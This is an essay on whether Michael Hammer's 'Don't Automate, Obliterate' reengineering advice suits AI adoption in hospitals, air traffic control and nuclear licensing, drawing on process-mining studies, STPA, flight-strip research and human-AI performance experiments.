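# Hammer's "Don't Automate, Obliterate" as a Guide to Using AI in Safety-Critical Organisations

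## What Hammer argued and why it is being repeated for AI

Business process reengineering is a management method that spread through large companies in the early 1990s. A company that follows it redesigns a whole process from scratch, using information technology to make the new design possible. A process here is the full sequence of steps, people, checks and hand-offs that turns a request into a result. The founding text is a magazine article by Michael Hammer, who ran an information technology consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate*, Hammer (1990) told managers to stop using computers to speed up old processes. The second half of the title became the method's slogan.

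Consultants, business schools and AI researchers now give much the same advice about artificial intelligence. Most of them have offices, shops and software teams in mind. The advice is less obviously applicable to safety-critical organisations, such as hospitals, aircraft makers, air traffic control services and nuclear plants, where ordinary errors can kill or injure people or cause major damage. These organisations have many old, slow processes full of signatures, double checks and hand-offs, the sort of thing Hammer wanted to clear away.

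### The argument of 1990

Hammer thought American companies had little to show for their heavy investment in computers because they had used the machines to speed up existing processes without changing them. Thomas Davenport and James Short made the same diagnosis that year in *The New Industrial Engineering*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They wrote that companies had mostly used information technology to speed up office work, at a time when information systems accounted for almost 40 per cent of US capital spending (some $97 billion in 1987, by *Business Week*'s count) and national productivity figures had not risen since 1973.

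Faster computers help little when most of the delay comes between tasks. Hammer's best illustration is an unnamed insurer's estimate that an application spent 22 days in process, while staff worked on it for 17 minutes. For nearly all of the 22 days, the file was sitting somewhere or travelling between people. If a computer had halved the working time, the customer would have had the policy only eight and a half minutes sooner. Hammer thought the hand-offs also created chances for error, left nobody clearly accountable for the whole process, and led departments to pursue their own narrow goals because no one saw enough of the process to do otherwise.

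Hammer wrote that business processes had often never been designed. A founder gives a chore to an employee, Smith, who improvises. As the business grows, Smith hires relatives who also improvise, and the next generation inherits their improvisations as procedure. Hammer imagined a company that sends its foreign accounts to the corner desk because Mary, who spoke French, sat there twenty years ago. He also described an electronics company that spends $10 million a year managing a field inventory worth $20 million, with procedures that date from when the inventory was worth $200 million and cost $5 million to manage.

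Most of the processes that companies did design took shape in the 1950s. They worried then about growing too fast, and well-educated staff were scarce, so the systems passed information up to the few people who supposedly knew what to do with it. Many steps existed only to make up for a lack of information. Departments repeatedly collected the same data because sharing it was hard. Databases had since ended that shortage, but companies had programmed the old steps into them.

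Hammer concluded that a company should look for the unwritten rules behind its processes, such as "Local warehouses are necessary for good service", and discard those that no longer had a reason behind them. A team drawn from every department the process touches should study the existing process until it understands what the process is for. The team needs to find out why anyone needs form 73B, rather than trace the form's route through the company. It keeps asking "Why?" and "What if?" For example, it might ask whether a manager signs a requisition as a control or to make a decision, and what would happen if the manager saw only requisitions above $500, or none at all. At one East Coast insurance company, regional offices had for years sent the home office reports that people there filed and never used.

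Hammer wanted to get rid of the old process, but only after the team understood its purpose. The slogan makes this condition easy to miss.

Hammer did not believe that companies could carry out reengineering in small, cautious steps. He called it "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result", but thought most companies had to attempt it anyway, because Japanese competitors and new ventures were developing products twice as fast and responding to customers ten times faster. He thought top managers had to push it through against staff who would rather wait for the fashion to pass.

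Hammer gives good examples of steps that had lost their purpose, but he never estimates what share of the steps in an ordinary process are like that. A fresh start makes sense if most of them are, but if only a third are, the team needs to know which ones. He also chose his example companies after they had succeeded, and reengineering's later record was bad enough that a writer in strategy+business spoke of a "calamity".

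### Ford and Mutual Benefit Life

In the early 1980s Ford's accounts payable department, which pays suppliers, employed more than 500 people in North America. Managers expected tidier procedures and new computers to cut that by about 20 per cent, to 400. Then they looked at Mazda, where five people did the same work. Even after adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, Ford estimated its department was five times as big as it should be.

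So the managers traced how a payment was made. Purchasing sent accounts payable a copy of each order, material control sent a copy of the receiving document when the goods arrived, and the supplier sent an invoice. A clerk compared the three documents on 14 items of data and paid if they agreed. The department spent most of its time on the cases where they did not.

Ford removed the conditions that produced mismatches, rather than using software to help the clerks chase them faster. Purchasing now entered each order in a shared database and sent out no copies of it. When a delivery came, the clerk on the receiving dock looked for a matching order and sent the goods back if there was none. Otherwise the clerk accepted and recorded the goods, and the computer matched three items (part number, unit of measure and supplier code) and prepared the cheque. Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending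 invoices. At least one kept printing them because its own accounts depended on them, then threw them away.

Where Ford introduced the new process, headcount fell by 75 per cent. In Hammer's terms, the company replaced the rule "We pay when we receive the invoice" with "We pay when we receive the goods". Ford found that redesigning accounts payable alone was futile, so it widened the redesign to include purchasing and receiving. It kept the check on payments but moved it to the dock, where a clerk could see the goods and refuse them.

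Davenport and Short also report that Ford eliminated three-quarters of the jobs in accounts payable. Their report is weaker confirmation of Hammer's account than it looks, because Hammer and Davenport had worked together in Cambridge from the mid-1980s, according to strategy+business, and both were promoting process redesign. Hammer adds that Ford's financial information became more accurate, but gives no error rate for the old or new process.

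Mutual Benefit Life, the eighteenth largest life insurer in the United States, put applications through as many as 30 steps, involving five departments and 19 people. Processing an application took at least 24 hours, and typically 5 to 25 days. The president demanded a 60 per cent improvement in productivity, and the management team decided that tinkering with the existing process would not achieve it.

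The team replaced the existing job definitions with one new post, case manager. Each case manager was responsible for an application from its arrival until the company issued the policy. A workstation enabled one person to do the work of 19. It ran an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists, and drew on the company's mainframe. For hard cases the case manager consulted a senior underwriter or a physician, who advised but did not take over the case. Average turnaround fell to between two and five days, and some applications took as little as four hours. The company cut 100 field office positions, and case managers could handle more than twice the former volume of new applications. The company also had to rewrite its pay and job-rating schemes, which did not provide for someone with much responsibility and no subordinates.

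A year after the article appeared, the company collapsed. The NJ Department of Banking and Insurance's *Inquiry to Mutual Benefit Life Insurance Company* dates the insurer's entry into rehabilitation under state supervision to 16 July 1991. The Los Angeles Times' *Mutual Benefit Insurance Fails After Run on Assets* (1991) attributed the failure to bad real estate investments and a run by policyholders, and called it the largest by a life insurer in US history. The collapse does not count against the case managers, whose job was to process applications, but it does limit what the case can prove. The only evidence is a few good years of turnaround figures, and nobody could go back a decade later to see how well the policies the case managers approved had turned out for the company.

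### The seven principles

From these companies and several others Hammer drew seven principles for designing a new process. James Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, numbers them in a summary of the article:

1. Organise around outcomes, not tasks, so that one person performs all the steps that lead to a result.
2. Have the people who use the output of a process perform the process.
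3. Have the people who produce information also process it.
4. Treat resources in scattered places as though they were in one place, by means of shared databases and networks.
5. Link parallel activities while they are under way, rather than joining their results at the end.
6. Put the decision where people do the work, and build control into the process itself.
7. Capture information once, at its source.

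Hammer gave an example for almost every principle. Mutual Benefit's case manager illustrates the first and also the sixth, since the redesign removed layers of supervisors as well as hand-offs. Ford's receiving clerk illustrates the third. For the second, Hammer described a manufacturer whose departments bought their own sundries from approved vendors with a bank credit card, because putting a small order through the purchasing department could cost more than the goods. Designers of particular workflows have to judge how well each principle holds where a mistake can injure someone.

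### Idea first or technology first

Near the end of the article, Hammer wrote that information technology offers many ways to reorganise work, but "our imaginations must guide our decisions about technology". He thought managers should be bold enough to imagine cutting an 80-day turnaround to two days, and then find the tools to do it.

His own cases fit this unevenly. Ford began with a goal, which it got from Mazda, and then used a database to reach it. At Mutual Benefit the president set a target, but the idea of the case manager came from the technology. The team noticed that shared databases and networks could put many kinds of information in front of one person, and that expert systems could help people with limited experience make sound decisions.

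Hammer later took that side himself. In *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), written with the consultant James Champy, he advised managers to think inductively. The team must be able to "first recognize a powerful solution", as quoted in O'Reilly's *Using IDEFO for Process Improvement*, and only then look for problems it might solve, including some that the company does not know it has. Two years later, in an interview with a magazine for public officials, he told Miller (1995), in *Dr. Michael Hammer*, that "Without the creative use of technology, there is no reengineering." He suggested taking a new technology and asking which rule it breaks. Electronic data interchange, which lets the computers of different firms exchange documents directly, breaks the rule that organisations have boundaries, because an outsider who has the information can do the work.

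Davenport and Short had argued for something in between. The conventional wisdom was to settle what a business function required and then build a system for it. They thought a design team should know early what the technology could do, because that knowledge changes which designs people think of, and they called the relationship between process and technology recursive. The most charitable reading of Hammer is probably close to this: people get ideas for designs from the technology and choose among them according to the purpose of the process. But Hammer did not say this in the 1990 sentence, and a manager who read only the article would come away with different instructions from one who read only the book.

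The disagreement matters in practice because a team that starts from the technology needs to be right about what the technology does. Hammer's teams could mostly take this for granted. A database at Ford either held an open order for the goods on the dock or did not, and nobody had to wonder whether it would be more accurate for some types of parts than for others.

### The advice in 2026

Some articles about AI cite Hammer directly. CIO South Africa's *Why the old BPR argument has returned* (BPR is business process reengineering) quotes his slogan and asks whether AI can deliver value in companies that keep their existing processes and hierarchies. More often, articles repeat the argument without naming him.

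Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues at Microsoft Research give the fullest version of the argument in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026). They argue that AI has so far changed less than people expected mainly because most organisations use it to speed up tasks inside workflows designed before AI existed, which is close to what Hammer argued in 1990. They describe three stages.

In augmentation, AI helps with single tasks, such as drafting an email or summarising a document, and people keep control of the sequence, the judgement and the responsibility. This speeds up the drafting, but the draft still needs the same approval. In automation, people hand routine tasks to AI entirely. For a teacher, the system writes the lesson plan, sets the test and helps with the grading. The forms, queues and meetings around those tasks remain. In reconstruction, the organisation rebuilds the workflow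 around AI's strengths, which Rothschild and colleagues identify as speed, parallel work, memory, continuous monitoring and direct exchange between machines. It reorders some steps, drops some and turns others into constraints that an auditor can inspect.

They compare AI to the electric motor. Factories that replaced steam engines with motors gained a little, but productivity surged only after owners rearranged the factory floor to suit the motors. They expect a "productivity J-curve", in which measured output stays flat or dips while firms invest in new data, systems and habits, then rises.

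Rothschild and colleagues also explain why firms stop at automation. Automation brings gains at low risk, while reconstruction needs a large investment before it returns anything, and managers have revenue targets to meet in the meantime. Established firms can afford to rebuild but have little wish to disrupt themselves, while newer firms are willing but lack the money. Reconstruction also depends on things that hardly exist yet, including clean, machine-readable data, ways to inspect what an AI agent has done, and clear liability when it goes wrong. They worry that companies that stop at automation will lock in systems built around their old workflows, which will become ever more expensive to replace.

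On this account, competition eventually makes firms change, because some entrant without old systems will show that the rebuilt workflow is better. That mechanism is weak in several safety-critical fields. For example, no start-up can open a rival air traffic control service over the same airspace. The paper also argues for a position without testing it. Its worked examples from shopping, education, news and coding are illustrations, and it describes reconstruction as early and uneven, with coding among the first places to show parts of it.

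Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan make a managerial version of the argument in MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, published in October 2026. They argue that asking which tasks to automate and which to augment made sense while AI assisted individual employees. Now that AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps, can carry out large parts of a workflow, they think leaders should redesign workflows around what agents do distinctively well and use the gains for growth as well as savings. Because each redesign takes a lot of investment, they advise companies to choose only a few workflows. Their criteria include how much a workflow matters to the company's strategy, how well the technology suits it, whether the organisation is ready for the change, what legal and fairness problems it might cause, and how much it would pay back. The list is sensible for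 a bank, but it does not name physical harm to people, which a hospital would have to add, probably at the top.

Consultants offer a plainer version of this advice, which is to fix the process before adding AI. Brad DeMent is a partner at a consultancy that advises on process design, so he has an interest in this conclusion. In *AI productivity starts with redesigning the work*, published in *Newsweek*, DeMent (2026) describes a case much like Ford's. He says a global technology company traced many of its accounts payable problems to its purchase orders. It improved these until about 70 per cent needed no intervention from a buyer, and only then worked on using AI further along in accounts payable. DeMent praises this as "incremental progress", a phrase Hammer would probably have used as a criticism. In Fortune (2026), Laura Weis of the advertising group WPP makes a similar point about people,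 saying that adding AI to a team that works badly produces more noise.

These writers in effect each take up a different part of Hammer's message. DeMent wants organisations to fix the process first and then add AI where it has been shown to help. Rothschild and colleagues want them to rebuild the process around AI from the start. A hospital that took DeMent's advice might find that the repaired process needed very little AI. If it followed Rothschild and colleagues, it would have to judge what AI can reliably do before the new process had ever run, which is a much bigger risk when patients are exposed to the result.

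### Speeding up, substitution and redesign

Three terms distinguish the choices a safety-critical organisation has. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors write prescriptions, a pharmacist checks each one and a nurse gives the drug.

- **Speeding up** means that AI helps with a step while the order of steps, the roles and the checks stay as they were. Software marks possible drug interactions, and the pharmacist still reads every prescription.
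- **Substitution** means that AI takes over a step or role that a person held while the rest of the process stays as it was. The software approves the prescriptions. The doctor and the nurse carry on as before, perhaps still supposing that a pharmacist has looked.
- **Redesign** means that the organisation changes the steps, their order, the roles and the checks around what AI can and cannot do. The software checks the prescription while the doctor is still writing it, pharmacists move to the wards to deal with complicated patients, and the nurse's check at the bedside changes to cover the mistakes that the software tends to miss.

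Speeding up roughly corresponds to what Rothschild and colleagues call augmentation, and redesign to what they call reconstruction. Their automation overlaps with substitution, but they object to stopping there because the firm forgoes economic gains. In the pharmacy, the more pressing objection is that a nurse relies on a check that no longer happens.

### Errors that money can repair

Hammer's two main cases were about paperwork. Ford could ask for its money back if it paid the wrong supplier, and a case manager who misjudged an applicant's health left Mutual Benefit with one badly priced policy among thousands. The only physical work elsewhere in the article is the development of photocopiers and customers replacing parts in their own electronic equipment. The examples from 2026 are similar, mostly purchase orders, shopping and lesson plans.

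Much of Hammer's argument depends on this, though he doesn't state it. An all-or-nothing change with an uncertain result is a reasonable gamble for a company that is losing to its competitors and can correct its mistakes as they turn up. His measure of success also depends on it. He urged managers to imagine eliminating 80 per cent of errors. In accounts payable that would be a gain almost whatever errors remained, because one wrong payment is much like another. But a new process for handling prescriptions could make 80 per cent fewer errors and still kill more patients than the old one, if the remaining errors include a dangerous kind that the pharmacist used to catch.

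## Finding out what each existing step is for

Before a hospital or an airline adds AI to a process, it needs an inventory of the process as staff carry it out that lists each step, who does it, what they look at, who gets the result, and why the step exists. Why a step exists is the hardest part to fill in. Hammer's teams had to find this out too when they asked why anyone needed form 73B. In an office, they could usually do so by following the form to its last reader. If that reader only filed it, the company could stop producing it.

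In a safety-critical organisation, this test can give the wrong answer because a step that nobody seems to use may still be preventing deaths.

Sometimes a step exists because of a past accident. Many hospital pharmacies dilute the cancer drug vincristine in a small bag of fluid, although filling a syringe would be quicker. Vincristine is meant for a vein and is nearly always fatal if injected into the spine. Patients have died because a doctor mistook a syringe of vincristine for one holding a spinal drug, which is unlikely to happen with a bag. A team that studied only the pharmacy's workload would see that the bag is slower, but not why it is used.

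Other steps look useless because they rarely find anything. Suppose a second check on prescriptions has found no dangerous errors in 10,000 cases. By the statistical rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. The rate of dangerous errors could therefore be as high as 3 in 10,000, and each year a hospital that fills 200,000 prescriptions might be relying on the check to stop as many as 60 dangerous errors.

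A clean record also has several possible causes. The doctors may be good at prescribing, or they may be careful because they know someone will check. The checker may have stopped looking. If the doctors are careful because of the check, errors will rise once it is removed, and the hospital could not have predicted this from its earlier records. Boeing cut quality inspections in the late 2010s partly because they seldom found defects.

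### Three kinds of step

The inventory is more useful if the team sorts the steps by what they protect against.

Some steps make up for scarce information, as in most of Hammer's examples. In a hospital, a nurse rings the laboratory because the result does not appear on the ward's screen. Once it does, the hospital can drop the call.

Safety barriers stop an error or a hazard from reaching someone. The vincristine bag is a barrier, and so is a second nurse who sets up the dose calculation from scratch before starting a pump. Better information does not make these barriers unnecessary, because people who have all the information still pick up the wrong syringe.

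Many steps both work around a technical limitation and catch errors, often because staff found a second use for a task they already had to do. A clerk who retypes allergies from a referral letter is making up for two computer systems that cannot exchange data, but also occasionally notices that the letter belongs to another patient. If the hospital connects the systems, it gets the allergies faster but loses this check. It may not realise this, because nobody listed the check as part of the clerk's job. Ford's clerks also did both when they matched orders against deliveries.

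When a team cannot decide, it should probably treat the step as one that does both, because removing a barrier by mistake can kill someone, which is worse than losing time on a useless step.

### Watching the work

The written procedure is a poor source for the inventory of steps. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, explains that management's rules take effect only to the extent that people follow them in daily practice. The rest of the work follows conventions, which groups develop gradually because they solve a coordination problem. Safety researchers call what people actually do "work as done", to distinguish it from what the procedure prescribes.

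The gap between official rules and actual practice can be large. A French air traffic controller claimed that if controllers followed every official rule exactly, traffic could fall by half or more. A team that built software from those rules would automate a process that nobody had ever run at full load.

Somebody has to sit with the staff, on night shifts and quiet days as well as busy ones, take notes, and then ask the staff whether the notes are right. This takes months, and teams are tempted to skip it. The course in Jalali's *AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (2026) rightly has students map a bank's existing process and measure its performance before they decide where AI belongs. But the students receive a document that describes the process, which can make the work look easier than it is. A hospital has only its staff and a procedure manual that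 may be years out of date.

### Searching the incident records

Next the team searches accident reports, incident databases, regulators' orders and old versions of the procedure to find when each step first appeared and what happened shortly before. Retired staff may remember more than the files contain.

Controllers and pilots say "take-off" over the radio only when a controller is giving or cancelling permission to take off, and say "departure" the rest of the time. This rule, which can look pedantic, came out of the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which two jumbo jets collided on the runway and 583 people died. One crew had begun its take-off without permission after it and the tower misunderstood each other.

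This kind of search finds only harms that happened and were reported. If engineers put a barrier in from the start and it worked, there will be no accident to find, so the team can conclude very little from an empty result.

### Mining the event logs

Most computer systems keep event logs, which record who did what to which case, and when. Process mining uses these logs to work out the order in which steps happened, how long cases waited and how many skipped a step. It covers every case, which no observer could do, and it may reveal shortcuts that staff are reluctant to mention.

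Sai, Winter and Dijkman went further in *Data-Driven Heuristic-Guided Business Process Redesign* (November 2026) and had software propose the redesign. One of its rules normally suggests removing a step if more than half of all cases bypass it, the work is fairly short, and the wait is long compared with the work. In one illustration, 99.8 per cent of cases bypass a step that takes 12 minutes and has an average wait of about 18 hours.

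A mandatory compliance check could produce the same numbers. A language model, GPT-5.5, therefore classifies the step as redundant, conditional quality control or mandatory, based on the step's name, its place in the process and the evidence from the log. A hospital needs to answer a similar question about its own steps.

Sai and colleagues built 17 artificial processes by hand, each with a log of 200 cases, and recorded in advance which changes would be right. The rules proposed 12 correct changes and 22 wrong ones. The model approved all the correct changes and rejected 10 of the wrong ones, so half of the changes it approved were still wrong. At most one of these mistakes was a wrongly removed step, and the rest concerned other kinds of redesign.

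The steps in these processes were named with single letters, from A to H, so the model could not tell whether "D" was a safety check or a courtesy call. The decoys did not test this distinction either, since each differed from a real opportunity by breaking one condition of the detection rule. The benchmark therefore measured how well the system finds patterns in a log, and barely tested whether it can recognise a barrier by its purpose.

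The researchers also tried the system on two real logs of loan applications and simulated the redesigned processes. Average time per case fell by 8.7 per cent in one and by 61.5 per cent in the other, where most of the gain came from no longer handling applications in batches. Sai and colleagues did not evaluate quality because the simulation cannot capture it. They note that compliance rules are not in the log, so the model can only infer them from general knowledge, and they want an expert to review every proposal before anyone uses it.

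In a safety-critical organisation, the share of cases that bypass a step is a doubtful guide to whether the step is needed. Hospitals need a resuscitation team even though nearly every patient bypasses it, and at Mutual Benefit Life only the difficult applications went to a physician. The team reviewing the steps can still use a log to decide which to ask about first, but it has to find out what they are for from other sources.

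### Working back from the harm with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, can uncover the purpose of a step even if the step isn't linked to any past accident. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, developed it from the observation that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, because nobody kept the system as a whole within safe limits.

Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom and what feedback comes back. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe, considering four possibilities: someone fails to take the action, takes it when it is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Finally, they work out how each of these could happen and what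 would prevent it.

The table applies this to the step in the hypothetical hospital where a pharmacist checks a prescription and releases the drug to the ward. The hazard is that a patient goes without a drug they need or gets one that can injure them.

| How the release could be unsafe | Example | What any new process must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist does not release the drug | An antibiotic for a patient with sepsis waits in a queue | Urgent drugs reach the ward within a fixed time, even when a query is open |
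| The pharmacist releases it when it is dangerous | The dose is ten times too high | Someone compares the dose with the patient's weight and kidney function first |
| The release comes at the wrong time | The drug leaves before the morning's blood result arrives | The release waits for any result on which the dose depends |
| The release continues too long | Doses keep arriving after the doctor has stopped the drug | An order to stop cancels the remaining doses |

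A job description would probably mention only checking for wrong doses. If software took over that check, nobody would be responsible for the urgent antibiotic or the late blood result unless the designers had assigned them to someone.

STPA gives no probabilities, so the team still has to judge which of these dangers matter most. Its results also depend on how accurate the diagram is. If pharmacists often ring the ward to ask how a patient is, but the analysts drew the control structure from the manual, the diagram will omit the call and the analysis will miss whatever the call prevents. This is a good reason to watch the work before drawing the diagram.

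### Paper flight strips

Air traffic control has the best-documented case of a step that looked like waste. For each flight, a machine prints a narrow strip of paper with the aircraft's route, height and times. The controller puts it in a rack and writes on it. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin airport to receive new air traffic control system* quotes an official of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, as saying that American facilities print about 55,000 strips a day. Much of the information on them is already in a computer.

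French aviation researchers sponsored the study behind *Is Paper Safer?* (1999) because they wanted to know how to move air traffic controllers from paper strips to more modern systems. Engineers at the sponsoring organisation told Wendy Mackay, a researcher in human-computer interaction, that the strips mattered for the information printed on them. One manager called them "old-fashioned". Mackay's team then spent four months with a group of controllers at Athis Mons, near Paris, who handled aircraft between airports. The team took notes on more than 100 hours of work, filmed almost half of it, and showed clips to the controllers to check its interpretations.

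The strips turned out to support memory. A controller has to take each new strip from the printer and find a place for it, which makes them register the flight. Controllers who took over a position usually touched every strip and moved some of them. They could start directing traffic within about a minute, because the rack showed them what their colleague had been planning.

The strips also helped controllers work together. Two people could write on different strips in the same rack, and each would check the other's marks at the next opportunity. Whoever picked up a strip became responsible for the aircraft, and everyone nearby could see this happen. A planning controller with a problem for a colleague could leave the strip at the edge of the colleague's view, or lay it on top of the rack if the problem was urgent.

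Controllers repeatedly checked every aircraft, first on the radar and then on the strips, even when they had only one. Several distrusted tools that would spare them this routine in busy periods, because they feared they would stop paying attention in quiet ones. In the terms used above, the strips supplied information and also acted as a barrier. Controllers did much of this by hand and in pen, so an event log would not have recorded it.

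Mackay then visited other control rooms, where managers and controllers gave different accounts of the work. At Maastricht, which had reportedly got rid of paper, the team's host said controllers had moved to electronic strips. Over two days the team saw only one person use them, a student taking a qualifying test. The controllers said the electronic strips were useless because they rearranged themselves. They wrote notes on the backs of old paper strips. At Amsterdam's approach centre, the host said controllers no longer wrote on strips, then gave the team about 50 used ones, 80 per cent of which had writing on them.

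*When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?* (Durso, Batsakes and colleagues) drew on about 220 hours of observation at five American centres, where controllers said that marking strips helped them remember and communicate. But controllers who like their strips may overrate them, and an American simulation suggests that they did. *Air Traffic Controllers Operate Successfully Without Flight Progress Strips in Study* (Koenig, 1996) reports that controllers without strips performed as well as those with them and found the work no harder. They did watch the radar more, call up more flight plans on screen and take longer to grant pilots' requests, apparently to compensate for the missing strips. We also can't learn much about accidents from a simulation, because they are too rare to show up in one.

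Mackay thought that radical changes to the work would almost certainly overlook some of these hidden protections, and proposed keeping the paper and making it the computer's interface. Europe mostly replaced the paper instead, and by 2020 its lower-airspace control centres had moved to digital strips (Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger, *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems*, 2020). Paper has not vanished, though. Domogala (2024), in *Back to the Future*, found a stand selling it at a trade fair in Geneva, among exhibits of AI assistants.

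The United States is replacing paper flight strips in its control towers. The rollout began in November 2022 and reached its 26th airport, Atlanta, in October 2026, according to 95.5 WSB's *Atlanta airport gets major air traffic control upgrade* (2026). The FAA plans to equip 89 towers by the end of 2028. The contractor, Leidos, deliberately made the electronic strips look like the paper ones. "You can only change so many things at a time," a Leidos manager told FedScoop for *A look at the digital flight strip system used by the FAA* (2026). Controllers can also drag the strips where they want them, which controllers at Maastricht could not do. The system also adds functions such as automatic reminders of closed runways, which the FAA's *Electronic Flight Strips* lists among the benefits.

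Mackay's findings from Athis Mons may not all apply to towers, where controllers hand strips to one another as an aircraft taxis and takes off. The FAA promises greater safety as well as efficiency, and the real test will be whether error rates fall after each conversion. Still, controllers can evidently work without paper. The Maastricht case suggests they are much less willing to give up arranging the flights themselves.

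### AI-drafted nuclear licensing documents

Researchers could film the hidden work done with flight strips, but such work is harder to observe when the step is writing a document. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must give the regulator a safety analysis report, in which it describes the plant, works through what could go wrong and argues that the public would be protected. Applications containing these reports can run to thousands of pages. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and Microsoft announced that they would use AI to draft engineering and safety analysis reports for construction permits and operating licences, with people reviewing the drafts.

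Supporters regard much of the drafting as paperwork. In their view, engineers have already done the calculations, and the writer gathers the results from design files and puts them into the form the regulator expects. They think the step makes up for scattered information, and that a machine can do it faster without changing the analysis.

Critics reply that licensing is a process and the documents are only its by-product. A prominent critic is Heidy Khlaif of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. An engineer who has to explain in writing why a cooling system will still work after a pipe breaks may discover that it won't, or that two departments assumed different pressures. Someone who reviews a fluent draft has less reason to work through the argument, and may miss a small but important error.

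Both sides could be right about different pages. Describing the site's geography is mostly collecting facts, while someone has to reason through the argument about the broken pipe. Companies could learn a good deal by going through their past applications and counting the design changes and corrected calculations that began when someone was drafting a section. Sections that never led to one would be fairly good candidates for AI drafting, subject to the rule of three. Where drafting exposed faults, the writing was part of the safety analysis, and the company would need another way to make an engineer work through the argument before letting AI write the section.

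## Working out how AI will change the work it is added to

Suppose the nuclear company decides that an engineer will still write the argument about the broken pipe and that AI will write the rest of the report. The company still doesn't know how the engineer will work once most of the report arrives already written. Hammer's article doesn't address this. When he complains that companies "leave the existing processes intact", he assumes that a company can add a machine without changing its processes. Researchers who study how people work with machines have argued for more than forty years that it usually can't.

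### The substitution myth

In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Such lists later became known as MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts. An engineer using such a list gives each task to whichever side does it better. Much planning for AI still takes this form, with one column of tasks for the model and another for the staff.

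Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two human-factors researchers, thought the method could not make progress however good the list was. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), they argued that the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Researchers call the opposite belief, that a machine simply takes a person's place, the substitution myth. *Detecting Occurrences of the “Substitution Myth”* gives a simple reason to doubt it. Handing work to a machine creates a new job, which is making sure that the machine is working properly. If software approves the prescriptions in the hypothetical hospital, somebody has to supervise the software, which was nobody's job before.

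The claim is too strong if it means that automation always changes the work. *To automate or not to automate*, a paper in ergonomics, points out that people can automate some tasks with no overt effect on the operator. An automatic gearbox leaves most of a driver's job unchanged. In a hospital, the best candidates for this kind of automation are probably the steps that exist only because information was scarce, such as the nurse's telephone call to the laboratory. Most proposals for AI concern harder steps, in which a person makes a judgement or checks someone else's.

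### From doing the work to checking it

The classic account of how automation changes an operator's job is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants. She wrote that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

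Even a highly motivated person cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task" for a deeper reason. The company installed the machine because it decides better or faster than the operator, so the operator cannot check each decision as the machine makes it and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

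Taking over is harder still. Manual skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves both fade without use, yet operators need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has gone wrong. They also need to know what the plant is doing now, which takes time to work out. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Mackay's French controllers needed only about a minute, thanks to their paper strips. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

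For the pharmacist, this might mean reading only the 15 difficult prescriptions a day that the software flags, instead of all 300. The other 285 were easy and dull, but they taught the pharmacist what each ward normally prescribes, and so what an odd prescription looks like. Bainbridge observed that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts.

Two of Bainbridge's remedies are hard to reconcile with current advice about AI. She thought that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace the person can follow, even when a faster method exists. Rothschild and colleagues want to rebuild workflows around AI's speed, its parallel work and direct exchange between machines, none of which a person can follow. Bainbridge also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the largest investment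 in operator training, because operators so rarely intervene. That training is hard to fit into a business case based on saving staff time.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument about process plants and cockpits, based on other people's experiments. Judging whether it also applies to AI requires newer experiments.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people do a task with and without AI. Fewer of these experiments also test the AI alone. Without that test, a hospital can learn that its doctors do better with the tool, but not whether doctors using the tool do better than the tool alone.

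*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). But they did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The losses were in tasks where someone had to choose between fixed options, as most diagnosis and inspection tasks require.

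The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better alone. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment in the collection, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both outcomes with the same interface and pool of participants. In sorting photographs of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the tool only if they are good at the task themselves.

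Most of those systems were simple classifiers, and better AI might have solved the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis showed no overall effect in either direction for the studies from 2022–23.

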